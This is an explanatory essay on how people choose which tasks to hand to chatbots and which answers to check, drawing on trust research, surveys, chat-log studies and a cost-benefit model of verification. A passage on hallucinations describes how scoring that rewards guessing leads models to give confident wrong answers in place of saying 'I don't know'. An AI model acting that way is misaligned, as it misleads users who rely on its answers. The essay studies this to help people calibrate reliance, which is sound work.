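# How people decide which tasks to trust language models with

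## Trust, reliance and what counts as appropriate use

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to what a person types. Most people know these models from chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The same model can draft a letter, explain a tax rule or write code, but it makes more mistakes at some tasks than at others. People who use one generally know this. They accept some answers without checking them, check others, and don't use the model at all for certain tasks. A *reliance strategy* is a person's working rule for which tasks to hand over and which answers to check.

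Suppose Marta is about to open a shop. She asks a chatbot for ten names and keeps one. She pastes in an irritable email to a supplier, gets back a civil version, reads it once and sends it. Then she asks when her first tax payment is due. She copies the date into her calendar, but feels uneasy and checks it on the tax office's website. That evening her son has a fever, and she asks how much of a children's painkiller he can have at his weight. She reads the answer, then reads the leaflet in the box and follows the leaflet.

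The same program gave Marta all four answers in the same tone. She can judge the shop name and the email by reading them, but she can't tell whether the tax date is right that way, and a wrong dose could hurt her child. The way she used the program that day looks sensible, but it is harder to say whether it was as sensible as it looks, or whether most people use it the same way.

### Trust and reliance

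Marta felt uneasy about the tax date and looked it up. The feeling and the act often go together, but researchers measure them separately. In *Trust in automation*, a review that draws on studies of autopilots, plant controllers and similar machinery, Lee and See (2004) write that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". They define trust as a person's expectation that the machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is what the person then does, which with a language model means using its output in a decision or a piece of work.

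Lee and See link trust to reliance through a sequence taken from social psychology. Beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act unless something gets in the way. An operator who trusts the automation may have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on advice without trusting its source. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe someone who does not trust a bank advisor but still decides that following the advice is the best choice available.

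Surveys mostly measure trust as an attitude, by asking how far people agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI". Experiments show people an answer and record whether they use it. The two kinds of result are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed the AI's advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed it. One participant described acting on distrust: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

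How much people rely on an AI can also change while their reported trust in it stays the same. Schemmer and colleagues had people judge hotel reviews with an AI's help, and showed half of them which words had influenced the AI's verdict. People who saw the words changed a wrong answer to the AI's right one 39% of the time, compared with 30% for the rest. But the two groups reported almost the same trust in the AI, 4.4 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI when they should. So people who say in a survey that they distrust chatbots on medical questions may still act on a chatbot's answer.

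### One tool for every task

Older research dealt mostly with machines that had a fixed job. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also describe paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of automation. Researchers at the time called the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse. The usual terms now are *overreliance*, accepting wrong output, and *underreliance*, rejecting or avoiding correct output.

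According to Lee and See, *calibration* gives people some protection from both. It is the match between how much they expect of a machine and how well it performs. Lee and See also require functional specificity, which means that trust should differ from one function of the machine to the next, since the machine may be good at one and poor at another. Someone who trusts an autopilot to hold altitude but watches it closely on the approach has more specificity than someone who trusts it as a whole.

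With a chatbot, this second requirement matters most. The hotel-review classifier in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment had one job and one accuracy figure, 86%, which a maker could publish. A general-purpose model has a different *error rate* (the share of its outputs that are wrong by some stated standard) for tax dates, drug doses, arithmetic and legal citations, and the user usually sees none of these figures. A chatbot also lacks labelled modes. An autopilot has a panel that shows the pilot which function is running, whereas Marta moved from shop names to paracetamol by typing another line. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that such versatility can foster "an illusion of universal competence". This illusion hides the differences in reliability between tasks, which users have to work out for themselves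 from experience, hearsay and guesswork.

The wording of an answer is little help in judging whether it is true. A model can write a fluent statement that is false or has no support in its sources, which researchers call a *hallucination*. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens. Training starts with predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Grammar, spelling and polite phrasing follow patterns that recur throughout that text, so the model learns them well. It also rarely gets capital cities wrong, because they appear often. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, but even if the text gives it only once, or never, the model can still complete the sentence "She was born on" with a plausible date. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays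 in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the text contains no errors.

Later training removes many of these errors, but the usual tests hinder this. Most of them give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of it wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer far more often and made many fewer errors. Developers who choose between models by such scores will tend to keep the one that guesses more. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, each gave a different and quite specific wrong answer.

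A model's training text ends at a fixed date, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use* points out, so it may not include a tax deadline that has since moved. Web search can find the new deadline, and it can also find a page that states a fact the model might otherwise get wrong. But the user still has to read the page. The Decoder, reporting on a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, distinguishes citations to sources that don't exist from citations to real sources that don't support the claim. Search mainly reduces the first kind of error, though *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that between 3% and 13% of the links from the models it tested were invented. A chatbot that can search may also miss recent news. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) recounts a test by *Wired*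 in which some platforms gave wildly inaccurate answers about the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

### What "appropriate" means

The most common definition of *appropriate reliance* is following the AI when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. This is easy to apply in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the correct answers. Outside the laboratory, people can't meet this standard because they have to decide whether to follow an answer before they know if it is right. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time and a person working alone is right half the time. The person's best policy is to follow the AI every time, but under this definition they would be overrelying on it in the 1% of cases where it is wrong.

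Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) extend this objection in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. When a person with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on the AI too little. But when researchers apply the usual definition to the same data, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests the person relied on the AI too much.

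A more workable definition is that reliance is appropriate when using the output serves the person better than the alternatives, such as guessing, searching or calling a pharmacist. This definition takes into account the time and effort of checking, as well as the stakes. Chu and Huang (2026) note in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* that even a reliable contribution may be worth checking when an error would be severe.

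Experiments need something they can count, though, and the most influential recipe comes from Schemmer and colleagues. A participant first answers a question alone. Then the AI's answer appears. Then the participant answers again, free to switch or to stay. If the first answer and the advice agree, the case drops out of the score, since nobody can tell whether a person who says "fake" twice was relying on the AI or on themselves. When the two disagree, and one of them is right, two ratios follow:

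- good advice taken = switches to right advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right
- bad advice refused = refusals of wrong advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

Schemmer and colleagues call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both. Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse.

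An invented example shows why two numbers are necessary. Ines and Paul each answer 40 questions on which their first answer differs from the model's. For each person, the model is right on 20 of the questions and the person is right on the other 20.

| | Ines | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the model when it is right (20 cases) | 18 | 10 |
| Switches to the model when it is wrong (20 cases) | 2 | 10 |
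| Average reliance (all switches ÷ 40) | 50% | 50% |
| Good advice taken | 90% | 50% |
| Bad advice refused | 90% | 50% |
| Right answers in the end (of 40) | 36 | 20 |

Ines and Paul both follow the model half the time, so a study that reported only how often people follow it would not show any difference between them. But only Ines relies on it appropriately. Paul would have had 20 right answers by always ignoring the model, by always following it or, on average, by tossing a coin.

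Guo and colleagues compare a person with an ideal decider who uses every available clue, and they divide the person's shortfall into two parts. One part comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. The other, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it on the wrong cases. If the clues here were good enough to settle every question, the ideal decider would get all 40 right, 20 more than someone who always or never followed the model. The ideal decider would also follow the model exactly half the time, as Ines and Paul do, so neither of them loses points for following it too often or too seldom. Ines loses 4 of the 20 available points through poor discrimination, and Paul loses all 20. Advice to "trust AI less" would not help Paul, because if he switched to the model's answer in a random quarter of the cases instead of half, he would still get about 20 right.

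In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, participants who weren't shown highlighted words accepted 30% of the AI's good advice and 28% of its bad advice. They seem to have kept their first answers at about the same rate whether the AI was right or wrong, and those first answers were right only 55.5% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% rejection rate for bad advice as a sign that people could recognise it, but participants rejected good advice almost as often (70%). With highlighted words, the gap was slightly larger, with participants accepting 39% of good advice and 31% of bad. The researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, compared with its usual 14%, so the results show how people distinguish good advice from bad but little about how often they would be misled in ordinary use.

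Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the two ratios and another ten simply compared the person's final answer with the AI's advice. If a person and the AI make the same mistake independently, the simpler method counts it as overreliance, while the two ratios exclude it, so figures from different experiments are hard to compare. The simpler method has the advantage of not needing a first answer. Marta didn't have one, which is why she asked about the tax date. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to hers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions together with a model's answers, some right and some wrong, and scored reliance on right and wrong answers separately.

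None of this counting works for the shop names, because there is no right answer to switch to. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) observes that the same is true of much personal and moral advice. Ibrahim and colleagues think that overreliance may matter more in life choices and creative work than elsewhere, and may be harder to detect there. Most of the experimental evidence comes from questions with an answer key, so it supports conclusions about questions like tax dates better than conclusions about decisions like whether to leave a job.

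### Rules for tasks

A rule like Marta's, which sorts by kind of task, can work only if the model makes more errors on some kinds of task than on others. Schemmer and colleagues argue more generally that if errors fall at random and nobody can spot them, the best policy is to follow the AI always or never, depending on whether the AI or the person is right more often. So it matters which rules people use, whether those rules match the tasks where models go wrong, and how a chatbot's design can help when they don't.

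Researchers disagree about how well people decide which tasks to trust language models with. Some think people divide tasks sensibly, handing over those that are easy to check or where mistakes do little harm, and being more careful with the rest. Others think people misjudge where models fail, so they check the wrong things even when they follow their own rules carefully. A third view is that people's rules may be sound, but they don't follow them in practice.

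## Which tasks people trust language models with, and which answers they check

People had views on which tasks suit a machine long before they had chatbots. In 2019, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann reported that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective. Someone who thinks this way might let a program calculate a mortgage payment but not choose a birthday present. A common rule of thumb for chatbots is the opposite, to use them for ideas, which are a matter of taste, and look elsewhere when an answer has to be factually right.

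How far the newer rule has replaced the older one depends on what researchers ask. People's answers follow the newer rule when they are asked which tool they would pick for a job, but their answers about how much they trust a chatbot still look a lot like the 2019 finding.

### What people say they trust

For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025. They asked each person about two of six topics, chosen at random, so each topic has roughly 670 ratings. About seven in ten people trusted chatbots at least somewhat for information about public services (70.8%), climate change (69.8%) and legal matters (69.0%). The share was a little lower for health (66.9%) and elections (63.0%), and much lower for advice on personal relationships (37.6%).

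Relationships are the most subjective of the six topics, so the drop of about 30 points fits the older pattern. The high figures for law and health count everyone who trusted chatbots "at least somewhat". Only 18.7% trusted them very much on law, and 18.0% on health, and a person who trusts an answer somewhat may still look it up. Respondents trusted experts and online search more than chatbots on every topic, and friends and family more on every topic except climate change. They trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television, and much more than social media.

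These levels of trust are probably too high for the UK as a whole. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a platform whose members volunteer for online studies, and 92.7% of their sample had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. People who used chatbots at least weekly had between 3.3 and 4.5 times the odds of trusting them, depending on the topic, so a sample with too many users will overstate trust. There is less reason to expect it to change the order of the topics.

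All six topics in the UK survey concern information or advice, so the results can't show whether people trust a chatbot more for brainstorming than for looking things up. For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two thirds of them in computer science, to rate their trust in ChatGPT for eleven tasks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

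| Task | Mean trust (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Summarising | 3.05 |
| Explaining | 3.02 |
| Coding | 3.01 |
| Editing | 2.94 |
| Gathering information | 2.86 |
| Writing | 2.79 |
| Translating | 2.73 |
| Generating ideas | 2.73 |
| Problem-solving | 2.52 |
| Entertainment | 2.22 |
| Sourcing references | 2.19 |

Generating ideas ranks below summarising, explaining and coding, by margins too large to put down to chance. These students were therefore not following the rule "ideas yes, facts no", which would put generating ideas near the top. It also ranks slightly below gathering information, although that gap could easily be chance. Entertainment, a highly subjective task, ranks second to last.

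The newer rule does hold for references, which students trusted least. Ishaan, a postgraduate whom Bouyzourn and Birch interviewed, had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information. Then he looked up some of the references it gave him and found that they did not exist. Made-up references are easier to catch than wrong sentences in a summary, because anyone who searches for the title will find nothing. That may be why the students rated references so far below information gathering, though both tasks ask for facts. If so, their ratings partly reflect how easily they notice errors, and not only how many errors there are.

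Even the most trusted tasks scored only about 3, the middle of the scale. Low trust did not stop students from using ChatGPT, since more than half had used it to generate ideas. Marta, the shop owner, needs very little trust to ask for ten names and keep one. Another student, Tom, would not use ChatGPT for anything important, but was happy to let it debug his code because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". He can see whether the fix works, so he hardly needs to judge how reliable ChatGPT is. He was much warier of using it for long code, and said that beyond 30 or 40 lines it lost track of what it was supposed to be doing.

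### Agreement with one's own answer

People can also judge an answer by how closely it resembles their own. Liang, Crowston and You (2025) tested this in *The Task Matters* by randomly assigning 236 people to one of four tasks: completing a number series, which has a correct answer; thinking of alternative uses for an object; planning a visit to a city; or solving an island survival problem, which requires deciding what matters most. Everyone did the task alone, then saw screenshots of how ChatGPT had handled it. They rated how similar its approach was to theirs, how much they trusted it and whether they would use it for such a task again.

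Liang and colleagues found that people who saw more of themselves in ChatGPT's answer trusted it more on the survival decision (a coefficient of 0.49, where 0 means no link), the creative task (0.36) and the plan (0.32). For the number series, the coefficient was 0.21, too weak to distinguish from no link in a group of 55. The researchers had expected similarity to matter for the plan and the survival decision, where people want help that fits their preferences, but not for the creative task, because they thought people who brainstorm want ideas unlike their own. One participant in the creative task explained that if ChatGPT's list had shared nothing with their own, they would have concluded that it could not support them.

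The experiment is less informative about differences between tasks than its title suggests. The groups were small, and the margins of error around the four coefficients overlap heavily. Liang and colleagues also give no average trust score for each task, so their results don't show whether people trusted ChatGPT more with a creative task or with a number series. They measured similarity but didn't vary it, so some people may have seen a likeness because they already trusted ChatGPT.

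Still, the habit the participants described is plausibly very common. When people have no answer key, they compare the output with what they already think. This check is only as reliable as their own judgement. A person who starts out wrong will feel reassured by a model that makes the same mistake, and may reject a better plan because it looks unfamiliar.

### Health questions

Any rule for deciding when to trust a chatbot is hard to apply to health, because a wrong answer can do serious harm and is difficult to recognise. Many people use chatbots for health questions, though a cautious person would not.

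The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. These percentages are of all adults, including those who never use chatbots. Among adults who do use chatbots, 50% used them to investigate symptoms and 39% to understand lab results (Pew Research Center, 2026).

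Of the health users, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% found it somewhat helpful. These ratings don't show that the information was correct. Someone who takes a list of possible causes to a doctor and learns that none of them applies may still have found the list helpful.

People in the same survey responded differently to the health system using AI. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks like diagnoses and treatments, twice the share who were comfortable. Acceptance again varied by task. The most people accepted AI for translating for patients, and the fewest accepted it for deciding insurance claims. On the whole, people wanted a human to review what the AI did.

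In one survey, half of chatbot users consult a chatbot about symptoms, but most adults dislike the idea of AI in diagnosis. This is partly because the two groups include different people. Only 21% of adults who are more concerned than excited about the spread of AI used chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who are more excited than concerned. The two questions also describe different situations. Someone who consults a chatbot at home gets an additional opinion and decides what to do with it, whereas an AI diagnosis in a clinic might replace a doctor's opinion, and the patient may have no say in whether anyone checks it.

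Whether people use a chatbot also depends on their alternatives. A West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025, reported in HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026), found that many people turned to AI before or after seeing a doctor. But among those who had used it for health in the previous 30 days, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they could not pay. For these people, the alternative to a chatbot may be a search engine or nothing, so their use of one is weak evidence of whether they would trust it over a doctor.

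People who use chatbots more often tend to trust their answers more. According to Healthcare Dive, an earlier Pew poll found that 45% of those who used AI tools often or extremely often rated the health information as highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who used chatbots sometimes or rarely. The Edinburgh students who used ChatGPT more than once a week also trusted it more than the rest (3.43 against 2.85), and weekly users in the UK trusted chatbots more on every topic. None of these surveys followed people over time, so it is unclear whether good experiences built up trust or people who already trusted chatbots used them more. But the students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT slightly less than those who did not (3.06 against 3.35).

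### Chatbot or search engine

In *From Queries to Prompts*, Zubair, Alhassan and Bello (2025) gave 24 students and staff from universities in north-west England four things to look up. Two had short factual answers: the names of Lisbon's oldest bookshop and the least populated island in the Caribbean. Two were open-ended: how to train for a first marathon and how to start growing fruit and vegetables. Each person used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot for one task of each kind and Google for the other. An eye tracker recorded their pupil width, a sign of mental effort, and they answered a questionnaire about how demanding each task was.

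On average, people took longer to find a fact with Copilot than with Google (64 seconds against 54) and less time to explore an open question (204 seconds against 227). Pupil measurements and questionnaire scores tended to follow the same pattern. But only about 22 people provided usable measurements, and nearly all these differences could be due to chance. The only clear difference in the measures of effort was that people found Copilot more frustrating than Google when they wanted a fact.

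Zubair and colleagues told participants which tool to use, so the measurements can't show which one they would have chosen. The interviews afterwards can, and they show the rule "ideas yes, facts no" most clearly. Most participants preferred a search engine for facts. They used chatbots for advice, ideas and plans, and to improve text they had written.

Participants preferred Google partly because they were used to it, it was already on their phones, and they did not have to log in. They also found that chatbots took too long to get to the point and surrounded simple facts with context they had not asked for. Their other reasons concerned accuracy. They doubted that chatbots had recent information, and they liked being able to "go to the sources and then decide". Chatbots that search the web have since addressed some of these objections.

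People's choices look different from their trust ratings partly because people choose a tool by comparing it with another. Someone who thinks a chatbot's facts are fairly reliable may still use Google because it is faster and shows its sources. They may also ask the chatbot for ideas, even if they think little of them, because a search engine won't produce twenty ideas suited to their own shop. The UK survey is consistent with this explanation, since respondents trusted chatbots on most topics but trusted online search more on every topic.

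People don't always prefer the tool that gives them better results. Zubair and colleagues describe an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues (2025) in which people exploring a question with ChatGPT were faster and more likely to find correct answers than people using Google, yet participants still said they preferred Google. They also describe a set of experiments on finding travel information, in which people's preference for generative AI fell when the task involved making a decision.

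Some people use a chatbot and then a search engine. One participant would describe something he could not name, ask the chatbot what it was called, and then search for that name on Google. The chatbot gave him a guess he could not make himself, and the search let him check it. Such a question starts as a request for an idea and becomes a question of fact once he has a name to check, so he doesn't have to choose between the two.

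### Which answers people say they check

For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people open-ended questions about whether they check language models' answers. The survey was conducted online around the turn of 2025, and most respondents were in Germany and Switzerland. Five had never used a language model. Of the rest, 38% said they always verified the information they received, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did.

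A quarter of respondents said they decided whether to check an answer by how much a mistake would matter. They checked material for university essays or work, but not answers to everyday or general-knowledge questions. One respondent said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but reported only 70% to 80% trust when the answer had to be correct. The respondent seems to be using "trust" to mean willingness to rely on an answer, since a model does not become more accurate when the question is trivial. Surveys that ask about trust probably collect many answers of this kind.

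Another respondent was more likely to check an answer when a mistake would have a greater impact, when they could not judge the answer from their own knowledge, and when it seemed illogical. Others followed their gut instinct and verified only answers that looked wrong or unclear. This takes little effort and catches contradictions and absurdities, but it does not catch a wrong date that looks plausible.

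Some uses need no separate check because the person supplied the content. One respondent had ChatGPT shorten or rearrange their own texts and kept only the parts they liked. Participants in Zubair and colleagues' study described something similar for code, which they tested by running it. One said that "if it runs, the code is fine". This check is quick and useful, but a program can run without an error message and still calculate the wrong number.

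Knowing little about a subject seems to make some people trust chatbots less and others use them more. The respondent with three considerations would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions in areas they knew nothing about, but several of Zubair and colleagues' participants said they turned to chatbots for exactly the subjects they understood least. Each habit is reasonable on its own. Someone who knows nothing about gardening gains the most from an explanation, but is also least able to notice a bad one and so has the most checking to do.

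The share who said they always verify, 38%, is surprisingly high. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified it. They recruited their own participants through a university's channels, LinkedIn and email, so these people may be more careful than most. Their survey showed participants an example of a hallucination, and at least two appear to have lost trust on seeing it. The 38% may also include people who check less than they said, since some who claimed to verify everything admitted that they relied uncritically on summaries.

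About two thirds of the users had come across hallucinations, but most reported little or no loss of trust: 49% said their trust was unchanged, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a significant one. Nineteen people said language models were replacing search engines for them, while one had returned to "normal 'googling'".

### Checks that show up in conversations

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Logs of real conversations avoid that problem. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 98,007 conversations from two collections. ShareChat holds conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users had shared publicly. WildChat holds conversations with ChatGPT that users had agreed to contribute. Together they yielded 489,283 pairs, each consisting of a model's answer and the user's next message.

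A language model then sorted the users' messages into four groups:

- *Checking*: the user asks for evidence, reasons or confirmation, for example "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?"
- *Challenging*: the user says the answer is wrong, or proposes a correction or an alternative.
- *Accepting*: the user carries on without visibly doing either.
- *Not qualifying*: the answer made no claim or recommendation that anyone could check, or the reply did not engage with it.

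Biswas and Lin count both checking and challenging as *scrutiny*. After excluding messages that did not qualify, they found scrutiny in 28.7% of the remaining 368,644 pairs, while in the rest users carried on.

How often users questioned answers varied widely between conversations. Among the 18,847 conversations with at least five qualifying pairs, the researchers looked at the tenth with the highest rates, in which users questioned more than 70% of the answers. This group included 14.0% of conversations that opened with a request for technical help, 12.4% of those that opened with a search for information and 5.2% of those that opened with a writing task. If the type of opening request made no difference, each figure would be about 10%.

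This ordering agrees with people's reports that they question facts and code more than drafts. But the figures may not reflect different levels of distrust. Someone who runs code and gets an error message will come back and complain, which counts as a challenge even if they trusted the code until it failed. Technical help may therefore rank high because its errors show up quickly. A draft of a birthday speech, by contrast, contains few claims to check, and a user who asks for a warmer tone is not disputing a fact.

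The subject is also a weak predictor of what a user will do next. Biswas and Lin tried to predict whether a user would accept, check or challenge an answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.592 using the opening topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation. They scored 0.551 using features of the answer itself, such as expressions of doubt or links. People may well sort tasks by kind, but the kind of task is little help in predicting whether they will question a given answer.

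Whether users challenge an answer is also partly related to the conversation it appears in. After challenging one answer, users challenged the next 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% after accepting one. One challenge might lead to another, or some conversations might have more challenges throughout. To separate the two explanations, the researchers shuffled the order of the replies within each conversation. About three quarters of the gap remained, so most of it comes from differences between whole conversations. It is unclear from the logs whether those differences come from the user, the question or repeated errors by the model.

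The answers gave users little help with checking. Of the answers, 31.9% appealed to research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because the tool that detected these appeals was often wrong and the records may lack links that users saw. Users checked answers that expressed uncertainty slightly more often than other answers.

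The biggest weakness of the logs is that they record only what happened in the chat. If Marta had looked up her tax date and then asked the chatbot another question, the researchers would have counted her as accepting the answer. If she had closed the window, her check would have gone unrecorded, because the analysis needs a following message. Conversely, a user who asks "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although the reply comes from the same program that may have made the mistake. The 28.7% therefore measures how often people question the chatbot's answers in the chat, and the share of answers they verify could be much higher or much lower.

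One person reviewed a sample without seeing the model's labels and agreed with 89% of its checking labels, 92% of its challenging labels and 81% of its accepting labels. Nobody measured how many checks the model missed. The conversations end in 2025, so they involve older chatbots than people use now. The ones that users chose to share publicly may also be unusual.

### The rules, and where the simple version fails

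Across these surveys, interviews and logs, people seem to work with five rules, usually several at once:

- **Task type:** use a chatbot to draft, summarise, plan and suggest, and look up specific facts elsewhere.
- **Stakes:** check the answer if a mistake would matter.
- **Ease of checking:** use it freely when a glance or a test run would expose an error.
- **Own knowledge:** check what you can't judge yourself.
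- **Tedium:** hand over whatever would otherwise mean reading through page after page of search results.

The rules often conflict. Suppose a tenant wants to know whether a landlord may keep the deposit. The question is factual, money depends on it, and the tenant knows no housing law, so under each of the first four rules the tenant shouldn't take a chatbot's word for it. But the official guidance is long and a lawyer is expensive, so the tenant asks anyway. Two thirds or more of the UK respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat on law and health, which doesn't fit the idea that people trust chatbots to brainstorm but not to look things up.

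Under this split, ideas and facts are also separate requests, but a single answer usually contains both. Planning for a first marathon is the sort of open-ended task that Zubair and colleagues' participants liked to give to a chatbot. A training plan contains suggestions as well as claims about how quickly a beginner can safely add distance and how long to rest an injured knee. A runner who would look up either claim on its own may follow both without checking because they came as part of a plan.

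## The view that people divide tasks sensibly, by stakes and ease of checking

A runner who follows a chatbot's training plan without checking every claim may be making a good decision. Checking everything would take an evening, and most mistakes in such a plan would cause a few sore days. The view that people divide tasks sensibly rests on cases like this. A good strategy doesn't have to match trust to error rates, because people have to weigh the harm an uncaught mistake would do against the effort of looking for it.

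### When a check is worth its cost

Four quantities decide whether to check an answer:

- *p*, the model's error rate on that kind of question
- *L*, the loss if a wrong answer slips through
- *c*, the checking cost
- *d*, the share of errors that the check catches

Someone who uses answers unchecked loses pL per answer on average. If the model is wrong one time in ten and a mistake costs an hour, that comes to six minutes. Someone who checks pays c every time and still loses (1 − d)pL from the errors that the check misses. Checking is therefore cheaper when

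c + (1 − d)pL < pL, which simplifies to dpL > c.

A check is worth making when the average loss it prevents outweighs the effort it takes. The error rate is only one of three factors that determine this average loss, so a task with few errors can warrant more checking than a task with many.

Two of Marta's requests show how. The table uses invented numbers and measures every loss in minutes. Minutes are a crude measure of harm to a child but good enough for the comparison.

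| | One shop name | A child's painkiller dose |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (p) | 70% | 1% |
| Loss from an uncaught error (L) | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Checking cost (c) | 2 | 2 |
| Share of errors caught (d) | 90% | 90% |
| Average loss the check prevents (dpL) | 0.06 | 90 |
| Average cost without checking | 0.07 | 100 |
| Average cost with checking | 2.01 | 12 |

Most of the names the model suggests are poor, but Marta needs only six seconds to read and dismiss one, though poor names may also do less visible harm, such as crowding out her own ideas. Spending two minutes researching each name would save her about four seconds on average. Checking a dose in the leaflet in the medicine box also takes two minutes, but it saves her an average of 90 minutes. The leaflet would be worth reading unless the model got fewer than one dose in 4,500 wrong.

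The loss from a wrong answer depends on what Marta does with it, so it can change partway through a task. Once she has picked a name and is about to order the sign, it could cost her a great deal if another shop has already registered that name. Searching the trademark register is then well worth her time, even though the name came from a brainstorming session.

The formula slightly overstates the value of checking, because it treats a caught mistake as harmless. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a fuller version in which the person has to redo the task and may get it wrong too. In its numerical example, a failed task leaves a worker 14 points worse off than a successful one. Catching the model's error is worth at most 10.5 points, because the worker succeeds at redoing the task only three times in four, and the effort of redoing it subtracts up to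 5 more.

### Doing without the model

People can also do a task without the model. Marta's leaflet contains the dose, so she could have read it instead of asking. A model saves work only when checking its answer takes less work than finding the answer another way.

With three options, a small difference in skill can change which one is best. Suppose two colleagues write the same kind of report, and each needs 20 minutes to write one alone (these numbers are also invented). The model gets a quarter of the reports wrong, an uncaught mistake loses them two hours, and a check takes ten minutes. If they use the reports unchecked, they lose an average of 30 minutes per report. One colleague catches 70% of the mistakes, so checking brings her average down to 19 minutes, and she should hand over every report and check each one. The other catches 60%, so his average with checking is 22 minutes, and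 he should write every report himself. Huang and colleagues prove a general version. In their model, it rarely makes sense to hand over only some of a set of identical tasks, and a tiny difference in the ability to catch errors can change which option is best for a worker.

A worker's loss from a mistake can differ from the employer's. Suppose a mistake in a report loses the company two hours but causes the worker only 20 minutes of embarrassment, so that the worker's average loss from unchecked use is five minutes. Skipping the check is then best for the worker but bad for the company. A strategy can therefore be sensible for the person who follows it and still leave someone else with too many errors.

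### What Anthropic's staff hand over

Software engineers often make these choices. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, studied its own staff in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 records of work with Claude Code, its programming tool.

The staff's choices about when to use Claude fit this view well. They gave it work they could check quickly, and one of them praised it for tasks "where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". They also gave it self-contained pieces of a project, and code they would soon throw away, where a mistake would do little damage. One engineer didn't use Claude for jobs of under ten minutes. Another knew the team's code so well that explaining it to Claude would have taken longer than doing the work.

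Boredom also mattered. One person was less likely to use Claude the more excited they were about a task, and on average respondents said they would not have enjoyed 44% of the work they did with it. This has little to do with trust, but it fits the rule, since people lose less by doing without the model when they enjoy the work.

The staff kept high-level thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that called for taste or knowledge of the organisation. Design mistakes are probably among the most damaging they can make, because they build other work on a flawed design before anyone notices.

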